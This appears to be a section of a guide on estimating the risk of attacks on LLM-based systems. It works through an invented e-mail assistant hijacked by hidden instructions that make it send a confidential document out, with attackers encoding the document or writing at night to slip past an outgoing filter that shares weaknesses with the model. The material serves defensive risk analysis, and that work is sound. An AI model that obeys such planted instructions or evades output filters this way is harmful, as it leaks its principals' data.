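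The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of software flaws, offers a useful way to account for downstream harm. Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* dates version 4 to 1 November 2023. The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, defines the vulnerable system as the thing with the flaw and subsequent systems as other things that suffer the effects, which can include human safety. The assessor rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system and once for subsequent systems. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the six ratings. Version 3.1 used a single setting called Scope instead of these separate ratings.

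The company's website chatbot and its accounts assistant would get similar ratings for the vulnerable system, because both use the same model and the same hidden sentence takes control of it. For subsequent systems, the chatbot's integrity rating would be None, while the accounts assistant's would be High because an attacker can use the injection to move money through the payment system. If the assessor counted the payment tool as part of the assistant, some of that harm would move into the ratings for the vulnerable system, so the assessment should state the boundary between systems.

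These ratings cannot replace the dollar figure in the loss calculation, because a loss of $100,000 and a loss of $10 million could both be rated High. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that the basic score also describes the worst case for a flaw wherever it occurs, and organisations have to add Threat and Environmental metrics to fit it to their own systems. An assessor can still use the three ratings for subsequent systems as a checklist of what an attacker could read, change or shut down through the model, and then estimate the cost of each effect not rated None.

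## Combining the links into one estimate

Once every link has a probability, the assessor estimates the probability of the whole attack by multiplying the probabilities of links that must all succeed and adding those of alternative routes to the same harm. Both rules have conditions that are easy to break. Many security teams combine severity scores instead of probabilities, and the results behave quite differently.

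An invented example shows the difference. A company's e-mail assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send messages. An attacker e-mails it hidden instructions to send a confidential document to an outside address. Each such e-mail is one attempt, and the top event is company data reaching the attacker.

| Link | Probability, given that all earlier links succeeded | Attempts still alive, out of 10,000 |
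|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the model | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| The model obeys it | 0.02 | 100 |
| The tool's permission allows the action | 0.3 | 30 |
| The outgoing filter misses the document | 0.2 | 6 |
| Nobody intervenes in time | 0.5 | 3 |

### Multiplying along one route

The product of the five probabilities is 0.0003, or three leaks per 10,000 attempts. In general, for links 1 to n:

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(n given all earlier links)

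This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is exact even when the links influence one another. But the filter's 0.2 has to be estimated from messages that a hijacked assistant had permission to send, because only those messages reach the filter in a real attack.

The figures often come from different tests. Suppose the filter's supplier tested it on employees' accidental leaks and found that it misses 20%. An attacker might use hidden text to tell the assistant to encode the document first, and the filter might miss 60% of encoded documents. The calculation should then use 0.6 instead of 0.2, which triples the estimated probability for the whole chain to 0.0009.

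A permission either allows an action or forbids it, so the 0.3 assigned to it reflects uncertainty about which configuration the attacker will meet. This doesn't affect the estimate for a single attempt, but it does once the attacker can try again.

### When the links were measured separately

If the five figures are separate measurements and nobody knows how the links interact, multiplying them amounts to assuming independence. Without that assumption, all the assessor knows is that

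max(0, sum of the probabilities − (number of links − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest probability

For the e-mail assistant, the sum is 1.52, and subtracting 4 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.02, about 67 times the product. The true figure would be 0.02 if every message able to fool the model could also get past everything else, perhaps because only very skilled attackers can write such messages. It would be 0 if the spam filter stopped every message that could fool the model.

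These limits are known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that the separate figures alone cannot give a narrower range. They also tested the independence assumption on pairs of AI agents that passed work to each other, in 18,000 trials with no attacker. When both agents ran on the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90.0% of the time, far more often than independence would predict.

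For two links, the exact relationship is

P(both succeed) = P(1) × P(2) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that this makes multiplication a cautious estimate for a series of agents that all have to do their jobs, because the true success rate is higher than the product. In an attack chain, every "success" belongs to the attacker, so the same error makes the system look safer than it is. The problem predates AI. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a fault tree for a pressure tank whose original assumptions, including independence between components, led to an underestimate of the probability of failure.

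Srivastava therefore allows separately measured failure rates to be multiplied only when there is evidence that the controls are independent, such as separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying the rates gives a 2% chance that both fail together. Without evidence of independence, that chance could be anything from 0 to 10%.

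Testing links together narrows the range. If testers run the model and the outgoing filter on the same attacks and find that both fail in 0.5% of them, the upper limit on the whole chain's success rate falls from 0.02 to 0.005. In data on a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee only that the success rate was at least 0.2455 from results for single stages and pairs. Adding results for groups of three raised this lower limit to 0.4116 and narrowed the range by 85.7%.

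Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can give a precise but wrong answer. In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed, but the same data are consistent with anything from 33.0% to 46.5%. Collecting more data on single components and pairs doesn't show which value in that range is correct, and it shrinks the reported margin of error around a figure that may be wrong.

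Testers can avoid the problem by running the whole chain from end to end and counting the leaks, but this takes many trials when leaks are rare. Supporting a claim that the leak rate is below 0.0003 would take about 10,000 independent attempts without a leak, and people would have to monitor all of them as they do in normal work. It usually takes less effort to test each link on cases like those that got past the earlier links, as a forced-failure test does.

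### Adding a route that avoids the model

The malicious e-mail also contains a link to a fake login page. With a probability of 0.0001 per attempt, an employee types in a password and the attacker downloads the data directly, without involving the model.

If the two routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0003) × (1 − 0.0001) = 0.00039997

or about 0.0004. With small probabilities, the assessor can simply add the routes. Unknown dependence matters much less here than it does for multiplication. The total can't be lower than the larger route, 0.0003, or higher than the sum, 0.0004, so adding is always the cautious choice.

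A model that never obeyed a planted instruction would reduce the total risk from 0.0004 to 0.0001, or by three quarters. No amount of spending on the model would remove the remaining quarter, which could grow if attackers put more effort into the fake login page.

When two routes share a link, the assessor has to combine the routes before multiplying by the shared link's probability. Suppose two independent routes each have a 0.5 chance of reaching the same final check, which an attacker passes half the time. If a single result at the check applies to both routes, the probability of harm is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. Calculating each route separately and then treating them as independent gives 0.4375, because it counts the check as two separate chances to pass. In the Cline tree, both routes share the last three links, so they also have to be combined before multiplying by the probabilities of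 those links. When many links depend on each other, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

Expected losses from several routes also add up, unless two routes can cause the same loss. If an attacker steals the same document twice, the company loses the document's secrecy only once. Srivastava's corresponding limits for this case are the largest expected loss from any single route and the sum of the expected losses from all routes. The sum is the safe figure when the overlap is unknown.

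### Scoring the path instead

Early in a design, an assessor may have no probabilities to multiply. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) instead applies CVSS scores to a model of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools. Its attack-defence trees, which attach defences to the attack steps they hinder, cover interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records and loss of access to those records.

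They divide each attack path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. Each step gets an exploitability score from the formula in CVSS version 3.1:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a fixed number for each category. For example, an attack that needs no privileges gets a higher number than one that needs an administrator's account. Choosing the category that is easiest for the attacker on every factor gives the maximum, 3.89. The system is only a design, so Nagaraja and Bahsi take each step's categories from a published software flaw that resembles that step.

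An OR node gets the highest score among its branches, because the attacker can choose the easiest one. An AND node gets the lowest, because the attacker has to get through the hardest step. An ordered AND works the same way. Impact is counted only once, at the goal. If every step had its own impact, a long path would look more harmful than a short one with the same result.

In the prompt-injection path, the attacker first needs control of what reaches the model. There are five ways to get it:

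- taking over a user's computer (3.89)
- hijacking a user's account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting the web session (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The highest exploitability score for the first stage is 3.89. The second stage, the injection, can be direct or indirect, and both score 3.89. The path's exploitability is the lower of the two stages' scores, so it is also 3.89. The goal, interfering with medical procedures, has a high impact on integrity, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Exploitability and impact add up to about 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to a base score of 7.5 out of 10.

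Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the score for four sets of defences. Costs run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Defences | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Base score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails against injection only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
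| Harden all five and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' computers helps only a little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. This result is sensible, and it would be easy to miss in a list of separate threats. The last row is harder to accept because it shows that human approval, an expensive control, does not change the score once the company has hardened the preconditions. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can keep a team from paying for redundant protection, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. But if the reviewer stopped half the attacks that got that far, half as many attacks would succeed. The score stays the same only because the rule ignores every stage except the lowest.

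Another part of their method can make a system look safer without closing the easiest route. The injection step takes the complexity rating that most of its preconditions have, and a tie counts as high complexity. In their example with two preconditions, hardening one creates a tie and lowers the injection step's score from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other as easily as before. Because high complexity lowers the score, the tie rule errs toward understating risk, although they call it conservative.

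Across the three goals, 13 of the 15 attack branches have a base score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the system's exposure to the internet and to their choice to rate one impact as high for each goal. They describe the numbers as "primarily a ranking and comparison tool", but with so many ties, the scores do little to rank the branches before a team adds defences, and the attack trees are more informative. Alerts, logging and other ways of detecting an attack also don't lower the scores, because they don't make a single attempt harder.

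The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, which owns CVSS, gives a different rule for chains. An analyst may combine the least restrictive exploitability settings with the most serious impact. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user cooperates, and another lets a person with a local account take over the machine. The first flaw provides the local access that the second needs. The chain scores 8.8 under this rule and would score 7.8 under the minimum rule.

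FIRST also warns that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Critics find parts of the CVSS base score equation unintuitive and unjustified by the specification, as Mell, Spring and colleagues note in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. The paper examines whether the equation at least reflects the expert opinion of the people who maintain it. Even if it does, a path that scores 3.89 is not 2.4 times as likely to succeed as one that scores 1.62.

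### The minimum rule on the e-mail assistant

The minimum rule gives an incomplete estimate for the e-mail assistant. The lowest of the five probabilities is the model's 0.02, so the rule gives 0.02 for the route through the model.

| Change | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| The filter misses 2% instead of 20% | 0.00003 | 0.02 |
| The company removes the filter | 0.0015 | 0.02 |
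| The model obeys 1% instead of 2% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Improving the filter tenfold cuts the number of leaks by 90%, and removing it multiplies them by five. Neither change affects the minimum rule's estimate, which depends only on the link that is hardest for the attacker, here the model. Improving one of the other four links changes the estimate only if that link becomes harder than the model.

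It also exaggerates how much a better model would reduce the risk. With the login route included, the maximum rule for OR gives a total of 0.02, the higher of 0.02 and 0.0001. A perfect model would lower this to 0.0001, an apparent reduction of 99.5%, but the true reduction under the example's conditional probabilities is 75%.

The minimum, 0.02, is also the upper limit on the chance that the whole route succeeds when the dependence between links is unknown. The chance equals 0.02 if every attempt that passes the hardest link would also pass all the others. An assessor can report the minimum as a worst case for one route, but using it to compare improvements assumes that the worst case holds.

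The minimum rule is easier to defend when the scores measure difficulty rather than frequency. A burglar who can open the best lock in a building can probably open the rest, so the best lock determines how skilled the burglar must be. But even a skilled burglar may trip an alarm or run out of time, so the best lock doesn't determine how many burglaries succeed.

Ordinal scores, which rank things without measuring the distance between them, are useful for sorting a long list of paths before anyone has run a test. They can also show which step on a path is currently the hardest, and they fit into the systems that security teams already use to track software flaws. They can't be used to calculate an expected loss, to check whether a risk is below a company's limit, or to measure how much two defences achieve together. For similar reasons, Srivastava doesn't calculate an overall risk score or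 multiply ordinal ratings.

### Adding penalty points

Some methods add points instead. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a score for AI agents in financial firms, where one agent often depends on the output of others. Each agent starts with a score for its own potential harm, autonomy and tools, then gets 15 points for each upstream agent that has failed its tests and 5 for each upstream agent that the system has blocked as a result.

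In a simulation of 17 agents, the agent that executes trades fails. An agent that only formats reports has one failed and two blocked agents upstream, so its score rises from 4.8 to 29.8. It now scores higher than a working agent that reports the firm's capital, which scores 29.0. It is useful to know that the formatter is downstream of the failure, but the added points don't measure how likely the failure is to affect its reports or how much harm that would do.

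Addition also treats links that must all succeed as if each caused some harm by itself. If the e-mail assistant has no permission to send mail outside the company, the route through the model has a probability of zero, however likely the other four links are to succeed. A sum of penalty points would still include points for a weak spam filter and an easily fooled model.

Narayanan and Nagaraj recognise some of these problems. They describe an agent that searches documents with 60 read-only tools. A simple sum would score it at 32, close to the scores of the most dangerous agents, but their method caps the points for tools and gives it 9.2. They also use penalty points as a rough measure of how deeply a failure affects an agent, but not to decide whether to block it. The system uses the graph to block every agent downstream of a failure, however many points it has, which meant six agents in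 the simulation. If it instead blocked agents at 15 points, three blocked agents upstream would count as much as one failed agent, simply because somebody set the penalties at 5 and 15.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each of the five figures behind the e-mail assistant's 0.0003 is uncertain, so the assessor can give each link a range and calculate the resulting range for the whole chain. Murray and colleagues ask for the minimum and maximum plausible success rates of an attack step before settling on one probability, which makes it harder to start from a favourite number and add a token margin. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example.

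| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| The model obeys it | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The tool's permission allows the action | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The outgoing filter misses the document | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nobody intervenes in time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.0000075, and multiplying all the high values gives 0.012. Both are possible but unlikely, since every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the values in between are. A computer draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the five and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) also multiplies step probabilities and simulates many trials to get a distribution of outcomes.

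The assessor also has to choose how to draw from each range. Here the computer draws on a ratio scale, so that half the central value is as likely as double. The results then have these features:

- **Median:** 0.0003, the same as the original product.
- **Mean:** about 0.0005.
- **Middle 90% of results:** from about 0.00005 to 0.0017.
- **Share above 0.001:** about 14%.

The mean is higher than the median because the results can rise much further above 0.0003 than they can fall below it. Expected loss depends on the mean, so an assessor who only multiplied the central values would understate the loss by about 40%. The spread matters too. If the company's limit were 0.001 per attempt, the mean would be well below it, but there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that the true figure exceeded it.

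Sampling also shows which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. In this example, the model's range is the widest and accounts for more than half of the spread on the ratio scale. If further tests confirmed that the model obeys exactly 2% of messages, the middle 90% would narrow to roughly 0.0001 to 0.001. Knowing the exact share of messages that reach the model would make almost no difference. The link with the widest range isn't necessarily the one most worth fixing, because the range measures uncertainty about the link, not the benefit of improving it.

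These results assume that the errors in the five estimates are unrelated. If the same experts supplied all the figures and underestimated the attacker's skill, every figure could be too low. In the extreme case, the computer would draw all five values from the same relative position in their ranges. The median would still be 0.0003, but the mean would rise to about 0.0016 and the middle 90% of results would run from about 0.00001 to 0.008. Running the simulation both ways is worthwhile when the estimates share a source.

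Sampling still requires knowing how the links interact, because each run multiplies the five values, which is correct only if they are conditional probabilities or the links are independent. When no model of dependence is defensible, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats the joint probabilities as unknown and considers every combination that fits the separate estimates. For separate measurements with the ranges above, this approach allows any chain probability from 0 to 0.08, the top of the model's range. A range that wide can't guide many decisions, but it shows that the company's separate tests have established very little about the chain as a whole.

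When an assessor compares a system before and after a change, everything the change doesn't affect has to take the same value on both sides. Srivastava works through an invented case in which monitoring contains between 25.2% and 57.6% of failures, and the expected loss without it is between $1,000 and $12,000 (assuming the currency is dollars). With the same starting loss on both sides, monitoring saves between $252 and $6,912. Calculating a range for each loss separately and then subtracting gives a different result, in which monitoring could save up to $11,576 or cost the company $7,976. The negative figure is an error that comes from comparing a low loss without monitoring to a high loss with it, as if these were two different systems. In a simulation, the assessor can avoid this error by using the same random draws for both versions and changing only the link that the new control affects.

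## Correcting for repeated attempts, shared causes and adaptive attackers

The 0.0003 estimate for the e-mail assistant covers one malicious e-mail from an attacker who behaves as the tests assumed. The company will face many such e-mails over a year, some of its safeguards may share a weakness, and attackers will change methods that fail. The corrections below cover only the route through the model, not the fake login page.

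### A thousand attempts a year

If attackers send 1,000 malicious e-mails a year, they cause 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3 leaks a year on average. The chance of at least one leak also depends on which links can turn out differently from one e-mail to the next.

A repeated link is one whose outcome can differ between attempts, as when the model obeys one e-mail and ignores another. If all five links are repeated and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in the year is

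1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1,000 ≈ 26%

The configuration settles the outcome of a fixed link, so the outcome is the same every time. The assistant's permission to send files outside the company is probably fixed. The filter is fixed too if it always applies the same rule to the same document. The 0.3 and the 0.2 then measure the assessor's uncertainty about the settings, and the chance that both links are open to the attacker is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If both are open, each e-mail causes a leak with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.005, and 1,000 e-mails will almost certainly cause one:

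0.06 × [1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,000] ≈ 6%

The expected number of leaks per company is still 0.06 × 1,000 × 0.005, or 0.3, but the leaks are concentrated in fewer companies. If every link were repeated on each attempt, about 26 of 100 such companies would have a leak, and nearly all of those would have only one or two. If the permission and filter were fixed, about six companies would have a leak, but they would average five each.

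| Malicious e-mails in the year | All links repeated | Permission and filter fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 6.0% |

The distinction hardly matters for a handful of attempts, but the fixed links put an upper limit on a persistent attacker's chance of success, however many more e-mails the attacker sends.

The expected number of leaks is the right figure when every leak does about the same damage, as when each exposes a different customer's records. If the company has one valuable secret and the first leak gives it away, the right figure is the chance of at least one leak in the year. Multiplying the secret's value by 0.3 would overstate the expected loss about fivefold in the fixed case.

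Also, no actual company has a 6% risk. A company's risk on this route is zero if either link is closed and above 99% if both are open. Somebody can find out which case applies by looking up the permission and testing the filter, but no inspection of the settings would resolve the 26%.

A link may no longer be fixed once the configuration changes. If the company changed its settings every quarter, and each change had the same 0.06 chance of leaving both links open, the yearly figure would rise to about 16%. Attackers can also turn a fixed link into a repeated one by varying what they ask for. A filter that always catches a contract sent as plain text may miss the same contract in another format, so testers should force several versions of an action before they call a link fixed.

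### When one cause defeats two safeguards

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. Reliability engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor method. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes disabling all the similar components at once. For two identical components that each fail with probability Q,

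P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The left-hand term covers failures from shared causes, and the squared term covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If Q is 1% and the components share no causes, both fail once in 10,000 demands. With a beta of 10%, both fail 10.8 times in 10,000, about eleven times as often. Adding a third identical component would only reduce this to about 10 in 10,000, because the shared causes would disable that one too.

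Now suppose the company's outgoing filter runs on the same language model as the assistant. It reads the incoming e-mail and the proposed reply, then decides whether the company would want to send the reply. An e-mail that convinces the assistant that the finance director needs a document may convince the filter as well. If the filter misses 80% of the attacks that fooled the assistant, instead of 20%, the figure per attempt rises fourfold:

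0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0012

The yearly chance of a leak rises from 26% to about 70% if all links are repeated. It rises from 6% to about 24% if the permission and filter are fixed.

The beta-factor method helps to interpret the 80% miss rate. If 75% of the attacks that fool the assistant exploit a weakness it shares with the filter, the filter misses all of those and, as before, 20% of the rest, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8. Engineers designed the method for identical components, so applying it here is a stretch, but doing so separates the shared weakness from the filter's ordinary errors.

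An ordinary test of the filter could easily hide the problem. Suppose testers force the assistant to send a document in reply to every attack e-mail, including the 98% that would not have fooled it. If the filter misses 20% of the documents sent in reply to that 98% and 80% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 21%. To detect the 80% miss rate, testers have to report results separately for the attacks that would have fooled the assistant.

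Borrowing a typical beta from engineering would be a mistake. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a closely related measure from US nuclear plants, the share of failure events in a pair of components that disable both. It averages about 0.02, but for failures caused by extreme environmental stress it is 0.219, roughly ten times higher. Such stress hits every exposed component together, as when debris blocks a plant's water intake. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should treat these failures as consequences of the event that caused the stress, not as random coincidences. An attack e-mail that passes through several safeguards is more like the debris than like ordinary wear, which is another reason to estimate the filter's miss rate given the attack.

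Good data on shared failures are scarce even in that industry. Wishart and colleagues would treat about a quarter of the entries in the dataset they review as undetermined because the values are so uncertain.

### Correlated errors between language models

The 80% is invented, but research from 2025 and 2026 makes a high figure plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this overlap is larger for accurate models and for models with shared characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy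 alone would produce. Switching the filter to a strong model from another supplier may therefore remove less of the shared weakness than the company hopes.

A vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

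On the same benchmark, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed together on only 1.6%. That is still far more than independent errors would produce. If every model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed together on about 3 questions in 100,000. Instead of following the majority, a filter could hold back any message that even one model flags, which would stop more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

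These results come from ordinary tasks with no attacker present. An attacker might search for text that fools both models, which would increase the overlap, or might tune the text so closely to one model that it fails on the other, which would reduce the overlap. Because either is possible, the company should test its own pair.

A published overlap figure may also have the wrong denominator for an attack chain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by all the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose the assistant fails on ten attacks, and the filter misses eight of those plus another ten that the assistant resisted. The paper's measure would give an overlap of 8 out of 20, or 40%. The risk calculation for the chain needs the share of the assistant's failures that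 the filter also misses, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, although analysts can rarely justify that assumption. They add that the number of pairs to check grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. An assessor with limited time can start with the links that share a model, a supplier, training data or a member of staff.

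### Attackers who choose, learn and respond

Attackers who want the document will look for the easiest way to get it, and their choices can change several of the probabilities in the chain. Correcting for shared causes doesn't account for this, because it still treats the attackers' e-mails as random.

Timing is one such choice. Suppose 60% of the test e-mails arrived during office hours and the rest arrived at night. Nobody intervened in time in 30% of the office-hours cases and 80% of the night cases, which averages to the 0.5 in the example. An attacker who writes only at night raises the figure per attempt from 0.0003 to 0.00048.

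An attacker whose plain requests fail can also switch to asking for encoded documents, which the filter misses more often. The figure is then 0.0009, or 0.00144 at night.

New defences also change which method an attacker chooses. Improving the filter tenfold on plain documents appears to cut the attacker's probability of success to 0.00003, but an attacker who responds by encoding the document still succeeds with probability 0.0009, which is 30 times higher.

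A risk assessment can influence the attacker. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker reads the ranking and avoids the top two because they are too well defended and the bottom two because they are too unlikely to work, the attacks the defender rated most likely will not happen. If the attacker instead tries whatever the defender rates easiest, the ranking will prove correct whatever order the defender chose.

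### The 2008 critiques

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist release. It used an event tree that ran from the terrorists' decision to attack to the casualties. Experts gave a probability for each step, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent.

A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in 2008. Its main objection was that an intelligent adversary's choice of attack should be an output of the analysis, not an input. Terrorists watch the defences and pick the attack that best serves their aims, so an expert's guess about that choice may be out of date as soon as the defences change. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

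The committee also rejected the way DHS had calculated repeated attacks. It found the mathematics wrong and added that every assumption and parameter would change after a first attack. The second objection also applies to the 1,000 e-mails. If the company notices a leak, somebody will probably change the permission or the filter, so the average of five leaks per affected company depends on nobody noticing. The calculation is safest as an estimate for the period before the company first detects a leak.

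In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, committee members Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) illustrate their main point with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This is right if each scenario is ranked separately. An assessor who added up the risks from all combinations of targets and weapons would not underestimate the total risk for this reason, but the sum would still not reflect that attackers move towards whichever target is least protected.

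Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the product formula behind several US infrastructure assessments, partly because it ignores correlations between its factors, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack on one system has a 90% chance of success on half of all days and a 10% chance on the rest. Attackers strike every day that the chance is 90% and never on the other days. Threat and vulnerability both average 0.5, so their product is 0.25. A second system has a threat and a vulnerability of 0.6 every day, so its product is 0.36. The second system has the higher product, although the first suffers a successful attack on 45% of days.

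Estimating vulnerability only on the days when an attack occurs would fix this error, because 0.5 × 0.9 is 0.45. Brown and Cox reply that vulnerability to an attack "given that it occurs" is hard to estimate because it depends on why the attacker chose that moment. A patient attacker who waits for better odds will succeed more often than an impatient one.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic assessment of terrorism, arguing that its probabilities are conditional on present knowledge, like those for earthquakes or machinery. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge that only the attacker has, and used a small example to show how much this can matter.

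An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills one million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which reduces deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, which reduces deaths from either to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, under three assumptions about what the attacker can find out beforehand.

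| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns whether each will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who learns nothing new will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance they will switch to A, and light preparation for both becomes the better choice. The defender's estimates of A and B are correct in every column, but the best preparation depends on the attacker's opportunity to do research. Anyone who can practise on a copy of an AI system has that opportunity.

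Brown and Cox's figures don't support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that some attackers will then give up. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Similarly, if a company sees fewer malicious e-mails, each one may be more likely to succeed.

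### Modelling the attacker's decision

The critics proposed alternatives to guessing what attackers will do, set out in the National Academies chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The chapter would keep most of the event tree, but at each point where the terrorist has a choice, the analyst would replace the probabilities with a rule that picks the branch with the highest expected damage. Events that nobody chooses, such as whether a device works, would keep their probabilities.

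A fuller version has three stages. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The best investment leaves the least damage after the attacker's best reply. Cox recommended a similar model with two stages, which is enough for the e-mail assistant. Suppose the company can either tighten its filter's rules for plain documents or have the filter decode files before checking them, but not both. Decoding would reduce the miss rate for encoded documents to 20%.

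| Change to the filter | Leak probability, plain document | Leak probability, encoded document | After the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Tighter rules for plain documents | 0.00003 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Decode files before checking | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

An assessor who assumed that attackers would keep sending plain documents would choose the tighter rules and see no benefit in decoding. But when attackers can switch to encoded documents, the tighter rules don't reduce the risk, while decoding cuts it by two thirds.

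This approach assumes that attackers know the defences and want to do as much damage as possible. If they know less or want something else, the approach overstates the damage, which is usually the safer error but can lead a company to spend money defending against attacks nobody would attempt. The approach also covers only the attacks on its list. The National Academies chapter recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers, to find what the defenders have overlooked. It adds that red teaming alone does not show how to divide a budget between defences.

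When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox suggest listing the plausible cases and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, that defence is light preparation for both plans, which results in 144,000 expected deaths in the worst case, compared with 342,000 for heavy preparation against B.

In game theory, each side chooses while anticipating the other, and the best defence may be partly random. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, apply this to attack graphs, where an attacker picks a path and a defender picks which points to inspect. Standard game theory assumes that what each side wants and can do is common knowledge. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. The defender then has to estimate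 the attacker's aims and information, which brings back some of the guesswork the critics disliked.

The simplest reply is to estimate the chance that a stated attempt succeeds, rather than predict whether anyone will attack. For example, the assessor could report the chance of a leak if an attacker with certain skills sends 1,000 e-mails to this configuration. The National Research Council committee recommended something similar when it told DHS to drop the stage that estimated how often terrorists would start an attack. Companies can estimate the frequency of attacks better than DHS can, because malicious e-mails are common enough to count, although company logs miss the ones that nobody recognised. The assessor still has to choose realistic attack methods for a conditional estimate, so they should calculate it for the best attack the testers could find as well as for a typical one.

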